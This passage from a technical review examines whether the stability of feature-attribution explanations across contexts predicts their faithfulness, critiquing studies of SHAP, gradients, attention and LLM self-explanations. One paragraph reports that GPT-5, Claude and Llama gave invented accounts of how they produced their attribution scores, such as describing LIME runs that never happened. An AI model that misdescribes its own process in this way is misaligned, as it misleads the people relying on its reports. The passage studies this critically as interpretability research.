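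This is good evidence that variance can detect a poor approximation. It does not test claim A, because the context never changes and "error" means distance from Shapley values that took more compute to calculate for the same input. Those values may themselves fail a faithfulness test.

The same procedure would work with variance across contexts, but the quantile only sets how many explanations the analyst flags. How many unfaithful ones the analyst misses depends on the AUC. Suppose 20% of explanations are unfaithful and the analyst flags the 20% with the highest variance. If the variance scores of faithful and unfaithful explanations are normally distributed with equal spread, the results are as follows.

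| AUC | Unfaithful among flagged explanations | Unfaithful among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 8% |

At an AUC of 0.7, most warnings would be false alarms, and 15% of the explanations without a warning would still be unfaithful. That might be good enough for deciding which explanations to check first, but not for certifying the others as faithful.

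To keep the error rate below a set maximum, an analyst has to choose the threshold using faithfulness labels. If 5 of 100 accepted explanations in a fresh sample are unfaithful, the true rate could still be about 10%. The threshold would apply only to the model, attribution method and set of contexts used to choose it. Adding word deletions to a set of paraphrases, for example, would probably raise the variance of most explanations and trigger many more warnings.

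### Explanations that models write themselves

The closest existing test of claim A is *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, by Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju. It examines explanations that InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about their own answers. The models either listed the most important words in a question or explained their reasoning step by step. The questions came from three datasets of arithmetic word problems and two of common-sense reasoning, with 100 questions from each dataset.

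Tanneru and colleagues asked each question in ten paraphrases, or sampled five responses to the original wording, and compared the new explanations with the first one. For lists of words, agreement is the share of the top three positions that contain the same word:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{1}{3}\,\big|\{w : w \text{ has the same rank in both top-three lists}\}\big|.$$

This measure is strict, so "Peaches, Jake, Steven" and "Jake, peaches, Steven" score only one third even though they contain the same words. For written reasoning, agreement is the share of steps that have a match in the other explanation. A second model finds the matches by checking whether one statement implies another.

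The faithfulness test for word lists measures almost the same thing as agreement across paraphrases. Tanneru and colleagues replaced the listed words with synonyms, then used the same formula to check whether the new list contained the synonyms in the same positions. A model that always listed the first three words of the question, regardless of what it used to find the answer, would get a perfect score on this test. It would also have perfect agreement across paraphrases like those in their peaches example, which change only the final sentence. A correlation between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that stable lists are faithful.

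Early answering, a more independent test for written reasoning, involves cutting the reasoning short at each step and asking the model for an answer. If the model often reaches its final answer without the later steps, those steps probably did not produce it. But the test's scores were computed only for whole datasets, so they can't identify individual explanations as unfaithful.

They report that agreement rose with faithfulness for word lists, and for reasoning on four of the five datasets. Both results are for InstructGPT only, and each is based on five dataset averages, with no correlation coefficient reported. With five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, either of which could affect both scores.

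They also claim that correct answers come with more consistent reasoning, but their significance tests give limited support. The difference in consistency was significant in four of ten comparisons for InstructGPT and in none for GPT-3.5. Asking the models how confident they were in their explanations was no more useful, since the average reply was 94%.

Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, repeated the test on newer models and reported the correlations. They collected ten explanations per question and compared several measures of uncertainty with early-answering faithfulness. These included Tanneru and colleagues' step agreement and the average distance between vectors representing the explanations. For their own measure, they had the model split its reasoning into sub-questions and connect them in a graph, then computed how much the differences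 between graphs varied. If uncertain explanations are less faithful, the correlations should be negative.

| Dataset and measure | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, step agreement | 0.03 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| BoolQ, vector distance | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| BoolQ, reasoning graph | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
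| GSM8K, step agreement | −0.12 | −0.40 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| GSM8K, vector distance | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K, reasoning graph | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The correlations for step agreement are close to zero on BoolQ, except for the DeepSeek model, and mostly weak on GSM8K. The correlations for vector distance usually have the wrong sign. For a measure based on whether explanations imply one another, the correlation reached 0.68 in the wrong direction. Whether spread predicts unfaithfulness therefore depends heavily on the measure of spread.

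The reasoning graph does best, with the expected sign in eight of ten cases, but its formula is odd because it uses the variance of the distances between explanations instead of their average. Ten explanations that all differed equally from one another would get a lower uncertainty score than ten that fell into two groups of five identical explanations.

The precision of these figures is hard to judge. Da and colleagues resampled each dataset 1,000 times in subsets of 20 questions, but resampling adds no information beyond the original questions. Even the strongest correlation for the reasoning graph, −0.43, would account for less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness.

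### Stability at scale in the Workday study

Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday tested actual token attributions on a much larger scale. They ran six models on 200 texts from each of three datasets and applied 18 kinds of edit to each text, which gave 64,800 comparisons. In each comparison, they used leave-one-out to find the top word before and after the edit. The average flip rate, or how often the top word changed, was 0.470 for encoder classifiers and 0.125 for decoders, which generate text token by token.

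| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label did not change | Overlap of top five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

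The gap is slightly larger when the label stays the same, so changed answers do not explain it. Model size might, since the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, and flip rates fell further among the bigger decoders. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of size and architecture.

Most of the gap comes from edits that damage the text. Synonym replacement and back-translation, which mostly preserve meaning, changed the top word in about 3% of cases for encoders and 2% for decoders. These edits matter most for claim A, because a faithful explanation should rarely change when the meaning doesn't. But when an edit deletes the top word, the top word has to change. Deleting 5%, 10% and 20% of the words at random removes the top word in up to 12% of cases, averaged across the three rates. That could account for more than half of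 the decoders' 20% flip rate under deletion.

The way Zhang and colleagues count flips may also exaggerate the gap. Their formula compares positions instead of words, which would inflate the flip rates. Choosing the leftmost word in a tie would hide this inflation in the decoders if they had more ties than the encoders.

RoBERTa kept its label in virtually all of its 10,800 comparisons, including those in which an edit removed a fifth of the words. This is odd, because a sentiment classifier should sometimes change its answer when a short review loses its decisive word. RoBERTa's output may have hardly depended on the text, for example because its final layer had not been trained for the task. The leave-one-out scores would then be tiny and their order close to arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy figures that would rule this out.

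They did not measure faithfulness, and they warn that a model could be "stably misleading". They still recommend the 70-billion-parameter model for audits and compliance work, at 636 times the cost of BERT. Their practical reason is that auditors had objected when correcting a typo changed the explanation given for a risk flag. That is a fair objection to an unstable explanation, but stability does not show that an explanation is right.

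### Faithfulness also changes with the prompt

An attribution method's faithfulness can vary with the prompt, even on the same model, which makes a direct test harder. Basu and Chakraborty found this when they gave GPT-2 the same sentiment task, SST-2, in five different prompts. The table shows win rates for attention and gradient attributions, with the difference in percentage points.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Attention | Gradient | Difference |
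|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52% | 72.7% | 62.0% | +10.7 |
| Minimal | 59% | 43.4% | 55.2% | −11.8 |
| Question | 72% | 47.3% | 46.3% | +1.0 |
| Completion | 64% | 67.5% | 64.6% | +2.9 |
| Quoted text | 74% | 60.3% | 50.3% | +10.0 |

Attention looks more faithful than gradients with the standard prompt but less faithful with the minimal one, so a researcher who tested only one prompt could recommend either method, depending on which one they chose. The model's average confidence did not predict which prompts gave faithful explanations.

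The reversal may not carry over to better models. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 was barely above chance on SST-2, which has only two labels. Sampling may also matter, because attention scored 60.6% for GPT-2 on the same dataset in the main experiment. In tests of seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, the researchers kept the tokens chosen by attention or gradients and deleted the rest. These choices did worse than random ones in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients. Some of the win rates were so close to 50% that they amount to chance.

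If faithfulness varies between prompts, one variance score for a whole set of contexts can't identify which explanations are wrong. With attention and the five prompts above, a high variance might prompt a warning, but the warning would apply equally to the standard prompt and the minimal one. A better score for a single explanation might be its distance from the average of the others. This would single out one bad explanation among four good ones, though it would fail if most of them were wrong in the same way.

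### Case by case or only on average

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both stability and faithfulness in more recent models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B decided whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera or a restaurant, and scored how much each field or word had contributed to the answer. The study used three prompts: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

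The three prompts often led to different explanations. Kendall's rank correlation between the resulting rankings of fields was mostly between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for GPT-5. Random sampling probably contributed little to these differences, because the researchers set the models' temperature to zero and the measurements varied by less than 5% over five runs.

Faithfulness was measured by removing a growing share of the top-scored features and plotting the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy. A small area under the curve means that performance fell quickly, so the top-scored features mattered. The area was between 0.13 and 0.32 for the models' own explanations and below 0.1 for two methods that alter the records and observe the output.

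GPT-5 had the most stable and most faithful explanations, which is consistent with claim A. But only three models were compared, and the results for Claude are evidence against it. Claude's rankings differed considerably between prompts, yet only one of six comparisons found a significant difference in their faithfulness. The comparisons covered only ten datasets and could have missed small differences, but disagreement between Claude's explanations gave little indication of which ones were better.

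CERTA, one of the alternative methods, is a clearer counterexample. It replaces values in one record with values from others and counts how often the answer changes. Its explanations were among the most faithful in the study, but for GPT-5, its ranking of fields had an average correlation of only 0.15 with a ranking built from its scores for individual words. This inconsistency comes from changing the unit of attribution, not the context, but it shows that faithful explanations can disagree. Similarly, two methods in the RISE experiments had equal faithfulness scores but very different rank stability. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that retraining the model can change faithful rankings of correlated features.

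None of this rules out a link between variance and faithfulness within a single model, because an F1 curve describes a whole dataset. Averages can also suggest a link that does not exist for individual explanations. For example, a larger model might have 10% unfaithful and 10% unstable explanations, while a smaller one has 40% unfaithful and 50% unstable. Comparing the two models would suggest that the problems are linked, even if unstable explanations were no more likely than stable ones to be unfaithful within either model.

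In the pooled results, 42% of unfaithful explanations are unstable, compared with 26% of faithful ones. Instability appears to predict unfaithfulness, with an AUC of 0.58, but only because it helps identify which explanations came from the smaller model. It would not help a user of either model detect unfaithful explanations. The same could be true of the dataset averages for InstructGPT, so a direct test should use a separate AUC for each model, task and attribution method.

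Teofili and colleagues analyzed correct and incorrect predictions separately. With two of the three prompts, Claude's explanations appeared much less faithful when its prediction was wrong, a difference of about 0.47 on their scale. GPT-5 and Llama showed almost no difference. But the measure is hard to interpret for wrong predictions. If the F1 score compares predictions with the true labels, removing the feature that misled the model can correct its answer and raise the score, which would make a faithful explanation of the mistake look unfaithful.

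Scores that a model writes about itself also may not behave like computed attributions. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had produced their scores, GPT-5 usually described running LIME, complete with formulas, but sometimes said the values were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb based on comparing fields, and Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next. None of the models had run an attribution algorithm. Variation in these scores may reflect how a model writes explanations more than how it reaches its answers.

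The evidence on self-explanations nevertheless comes closest to covering current systems. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are at most about a year and a half old, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger generations by December 2026. The attribution experiments used older and much smaller models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 of 2024. The leading companies do not give outside researchers access to their models' internals, and some commercial models do not return output probabilities. Outsiders could therefore run the full test only on open-weight models, while the companies could run it on their own models.

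## Why stable explanations can still be wrong

An attribution method can give stable explanations without ever using the model. For example, a method could give the first word of every prompt a score of 1 and every other word 0. As long as the analyst leaves the first word in place, the method's attribution variance and flip rate are zero, and any two of its explanations agree perfectly. In a removal test, however, it would do no better than picking a word at random, except on prompts that start with the decisive word.

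Pooled attention scores can be stable because they contain no information about which word the answer depends on. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly, so that each token in a 20-token prompt gets a score of 0.050. If a paraphrase adds one token, every score falls only to 0.048. The answer may still depend on a single word, because a token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight.

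Explanations of real models also tend to favour certain positions. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, trained 100 versions of the French model CamemBERT to tell news articles from opinion pieces. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score for a prediction back through the network to the tokens. For one opinion piece, 43 models predicted opinion and 57 predicted news. The highest-scoring words hardly overlapped between the two groups, but the opening quotation mark and the first word, "Aujourd'hui" ("today"), scored highly in both. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that the position of these tokens may be the reason. A token that scores highly for both answers does little to explain why a model chose one of them.

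### Explanations that follow the input instead of the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces a check for explanation methods that ignore the model. The researcher applies the method to a trained network, then to a network of the same design with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so the explanation should change. If it hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the trained network learned.

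Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an image classifier in stages, starting at the output. Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation produced the same picture no matter how much of the network they randomised. Its pictures resembled those of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores also stayed similar, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. A heat map that showed only the size of the scores would have looked stable even though their signs had become arbitrary.

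Something similar can happen with text. If the components of the gradient $g$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the gradient-times-input score of a token with embedding $e_i$ has a standard deviation of

$$\operatorname{sd}(e_i \cdot g) = s\,\|e_i\|.$$

A token whose embedding is three times as long as another's will tend to have a score three times as large, even if the gradient contains no information. Since a token's embedding is the same in every prompt, the same tokens would tend to get the highest scores each time.

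Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, which an analyst could have mistaken for a legitimate explanation.

A method can fail the random-network check even if its explanations depend on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. When a picture contains one object, a good explanation and an edge detector may both highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the check. An equivalent check for text would be to ask a model two questions about the same passage and see whether the highlighted words change.

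Passing the check proves even less. A method that drew its scores at random would pass, because its explanations of the two networks would have nothing in common. Noisy gradients could have a similar effect, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. The check and attribution variance therefore detect different failures, since variance is high for random scores but zero for the first-word method, which fails the check.

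### Explanations as statistical estimates

The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-network check into a formal statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

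The paper's proposed test uses the same p-value formula as Basu and Chakraborty's, but with random networks instead of random token sets. It applies one method to all the networks, scores each result with a quality measure $T$, and counts how often a random network does at least as well as the trained one.

In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's internal activations. These classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on the activations of 100 random networks. This is presumably because a random network still preserves a lot of information about which words a sentence contains.

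The paper does not try the test on attributions, and its suggestion for doing so has a flaw. It proposes setting $T$ to the correlation between the scores and the real effects of interventions, such as removing a token. But a faithful method describes a random network as accurately as a trained one. Leave-one-out scores correlate perfectly with the effects of removing single tokens in any network, so $p$ would be 1 and the method would fail despite being perfectly accurate. A better test would check how well the attributions from the random networks predict the effects of removing tokens in the trained one. The first-word method would fail this test because its scores are the same for every network, while leave-one-out would normally pass.

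The paper's broader argument is that random variation is only one source of uncertainty about an explanation. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that should correctly answer questions $q$ about the network $\mathfrak{C}$. For token attributions, the questions might be what the output would be without certain tokens. The average error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

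where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ measures how far this is from the truth.

An explanation can have no random variation and still be wrong. Take the earlier example of a fact that appears twice, where the output is 1 if at least one copy is present. If the questions cover all four combinations of copies equally, the best additive explanation gives each copy 0.5 and adds a constant of 0.25. It predicts 1.25 instead of 1 when both copies are present, and 0.25 instead of 0 when neither is. Its mean squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance of the output. More samples would not reduce this error, because no additive explanation can fit better.

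Several explanations can also fit equally well. Suppose an explanation only has to predict the output for the full prompt and for an empty one. With no constant term, any two scores that add up to 1 predict both correctly. A method that always gives the first copy 1 and the second copy 0 is perfectly stable, but its choice is arbitrary. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, or testing explanations on more inputs. Here, testing the prompt with either copy removed would rule out explanations that give the copies unequal scores.

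Finally, users may misread what a score measures. For example, when both copies of a fact get leave-one-out scores of zero, users may conclude that the model didn't use the fact.

### Methods that reduce or penalise variance

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced it for images after noticing that the gradient for a single pixel could fluctuate sharply between pictures that looked identical to people. If $M(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$, the smoothed version is

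$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They recommend a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

Averaging $n$ independent scores divides their variance by $n$, so the explanations were bound to become steadier. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye, mainly to see whether the highlights fell on the object, but did not measure whether the explanations also became more faithful. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in unsmoothed explanations could be a faithful description of the network.

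Smoothing also makes attributions slightly less precise for the exact input, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that some of the noisy input copies used in smoothing fall outside the valid range of pixel values, which adds new noise to almost every explanation. This could be a bigger problem for text, because adding noise to a word's embedding almost never produces another word's embedding.

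Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, add significance tests. Their method, MeTFA, explains $N$ altered copies of an input and tests whether a feature's median score is above a threshold $h$. If $k$ of the scores reach $h$, and $k$ is at least half of $N$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}.$$

With ten copies, $p$ is 0.011 if nine scores reach the threshold and 0.055 if eight do. A feature therefore needs at least nine such scores to be significant at the 5% level.

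MeTFA can also produce a smoothed score. It sorts the $N$ scores from lowest to highest, $e_{(1)}, \dots, e_{(N)}$, and averages those inside a confidence interval for the median:

$$S = \frac{1}{k_2-k_1-1}\sum_{a=k_1+1}^{k_2-1} e_{(a)}.$$

For ten copies and 95% confidence, $k_1 = 1$ and $k_2 = 9$, so the formula leaves out the lowest score and the two highest.

On images, MeTFA roughly halved the standard deviation of scores from RISE, a sampling method unrelated to the RISE of Sengupta and colleagues. Gan and colleagues also measured faithfulness by inserting and deleting the top-scored pixels in 1,000 images, and found that two of the three methods tested became less faithful to the original image. On a combined score where higher is better, RISE fell from 0.401 to 0.374 and ScoreCAM, which uses internal activations, fell from 0.466 to 0.433, while IGOS, an optimisation method, rose from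 0.236 to 0.277. All three improved on a new measure that averages over noisy images, but MeTFA also averages over noisy images, which made an improvement likely.

The results for text are more encouraging. Gan and colleagues explained a classifier of toxic comments with LEMNA, another sampling method, and replaced each word with a synonym half the time. MeTFA made the explanations steadier and improved their results in tests that removed or kept the top-scored words in the original comments. This is good evidence that reducing variance can improve faithfulness. However, MeTFA combines ten explanations by default, so it probably used ten times as many samples as LEMNA alone. Comparing MeTFA with an average of ten LEMNA explanations of the unaltered comment would show how much of the gain came from the synonyms.

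RoSHAP ranks features by $(1-P_0)\,m^2/s$, which grows without limit as the standard deviation $s$ approaches zero. A feature with a constant attribution would rank first however small that attribution was, and so would the first word in the opening example.

Xiang and colleagues developed RoSHAP for problems such as choosing genes to test. In a leukaemia dataset with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements, models from three training runs classified the test samples perfectly but had different top three genes. Models refitted on only RoSHAP's top-ranked genes were accurate. On a dataset of musk molecules, RoSHAP did about as well as other rankings. These tests measure whether the chosen features predict the label, not whether the ranking matches what a particular model depends on.

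Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, penalise variance when they look for knowledge neurons, which are units inside a model that help it recall a particular fact. They score each neuron with integrated gradients for several paraphrases of a query such as "The capital of China is", then combine the mean and variance of these scores:

$$s = \alpha_1\,\bar\phi - \alpha_2\sqrt{V}.$$

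Tokens A and B from the earlier example both have a mean of 0.40, but they would score 0.39 and 0.15 with each weight set to 1. Cao and colleagues then apply the same rule across seven languages.

Before combining each neuron's scores across languages, they rescale them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. As printed, this formula can give a consistent neuron a lower result than a less consistent one. A neuron that scores 0.500 in six languages and 0.501 in the seventh ends up with −0.21, while one that scores 0.5 in six languages and 0 in the seventh gets 0.51. Their code may rescale differently.

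Cao and colleagues checked their choice of neurons independently by setting those neurons to zero or doubling their activity. This generally changed the probability of the right answer more than doing the same to neurons chosen by an earlier method. Using one query per fact instead of several paraphrases reduced the effect by 14% to 18%. But that comparison removes the averaging as well as the variance penalty, so it does not show that the penalty helped. Setting $\alpha_2$ to zero would test this by removing only the penalty.

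The chosen neurons were also not specific to their facts. When Cao and colleagues erased them, the models changed their answers to about nine in ten unrelated questions. Erasing the same number of random neurons did slightly more damage, so the changes were probably due mainly to how many neurons were erased. Still, a neuron that contributes to every answer would look stable across paraphrases and languages without storing any particular fact.

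### What averaging loses

Suppose a token scores 1 in five contexts and 0 in five others. The table compares it with a token that scores 0.5 in all ten contexts and one that never matters.

| Rule | 0.5 in every context | 1 in five contexts, 0 in five | 0 in every context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| MeTFA's smoothed score | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0 |
| RoSHAP | no upper limit | 1 | undefined |
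| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The on-off token's attribution averages 0.5 but is not 0.5 in any of the ten contexts. In the earlier example, where an email and an invoice list the same price, both documents would average 0.5. A reader would conclude that the model combines them, although it uses only one at a time. Subtracting the standard deviation is worse, because a token that determines the output in half the contexts then gets the same score as one that never matters.

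MeTFA's significance test would reasonably leave the on-off token undecided, since it matters in some contexts but not others. But if the token mattered in 70% of contexts, the test would classify it as important given a large enough sample, and the result wouldn't show that the token didn't matter in the other 30%.

The mathematics shows when reducing variance helps. Let $\phi$ be the reported score and $\phi^*$ the true one, both of which may vary with context. The mean squared error is

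$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi-\phi^*)^2\big] = (\bar\phi-\bar\phi^*)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\phi) + \operatorname{Var}(\phi^*) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\phi^*).$$

If a token's true score is 0 in half the contexts and 1 in the other half, an explanation that always reports 0.5 has zero variance but a mean squared error of 0.25, while one that reports the true scores has a variance of 0.25 and no error. Averaging attributions across contexts reduces $\operatorname{Var}(\phi)$, but also reduces their covariance with the true scores. Averaging repeated runs in a single context doesn't have this drawback, because the true score stays the same.

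### The case for stability

Unstable explanations are still a problem. If a loan applicant corrects a spelling mistake and is refused again for a different reason, the applicant can fairly ask which reason was real. The auditors in the Workday study objected to explanations that changed in this way.

*Dead Salmons* offers a more formal argument. If an attribution is meant to answer certain questions about the model, an edit that leaves those answers unchanged should leave the attribution unchanged. If it changes, the questions were not enough to determine it. The argument is sound but applies only if all the answers stay the same, including what would happen if a given token were removed. Gan and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, like Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires only that the input and output stay similar. The email and the invoice meet this weaker condition, although a faithful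 explanation should differ between them.

A corrected typo is a better test because it changes neither the meaning nor the model's answer. If the explanation changes, an auditor needs to know why. If the model relied on different words after the correction, the reason given to the applicant was valid for only one spelling.

Stability also makes explanations harder to manipulate. When small edits can change an explanation without changing the answer, whoever controls the wording can choose a convenient explanation. In an example from Gan and colleagues, an attacker edited a picture that a classifier labelled as an abacus. The edits made the explanation irrelevant to that label, and MeTFA recovered a plausible one.

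### How much people disagree

Some variation in explanations is normal, even among people. Bogaert and colleagues asked 42 French speakers to classify ten short newspaper excerpts as news or opinion and highlight the words that had influenced them, using three colours to show how important each word was. They compared these highlights with the explanations of their 100 CamemBERT models. Their measure correlates each explanation with the average of all the others, then averages these correlations.

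People agreed more than the models did on the most important word, but the models tended to agree more when the comparison included every word. People also highlighted fewer but longer passages and were slightly more consistent on opinion pieces. The models were more consistent on news, with average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 on opinion pieces.

These figures overstate how similar the models are, because an average of many explanations is less noisy than a single one. If all pairs of models are equally similar, the correlation between two individual models is roughly the square of the reported figure, or about 0.36 to 0.64 for news and 0.16 to 0.25 for opinion.

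Part of the difference between people and models comes from the format of their explanations. Bogaert and colleagues rounded the models' scores to four levels to match people's highlighter colours and unmarked text. The models' agreement then rose for the top word and fell across all words, and both changes brought the models closer to the human pattern. But rounding creates ties, which Bogaert and colleagues warn can raise correlations by themselves.

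The human figures are probably a best case, because the researchers chose the ten excerpts from those whose category all 26 people in the first round had agreed on (16 of 60). The figures also measure disagreement between different people, just as the CamemBERT figures measure disagreement between separately trained models. The study did not test how much one person's highlights change when the text is reworded, which would be a closer human equivalent of attribution variance across contexts.
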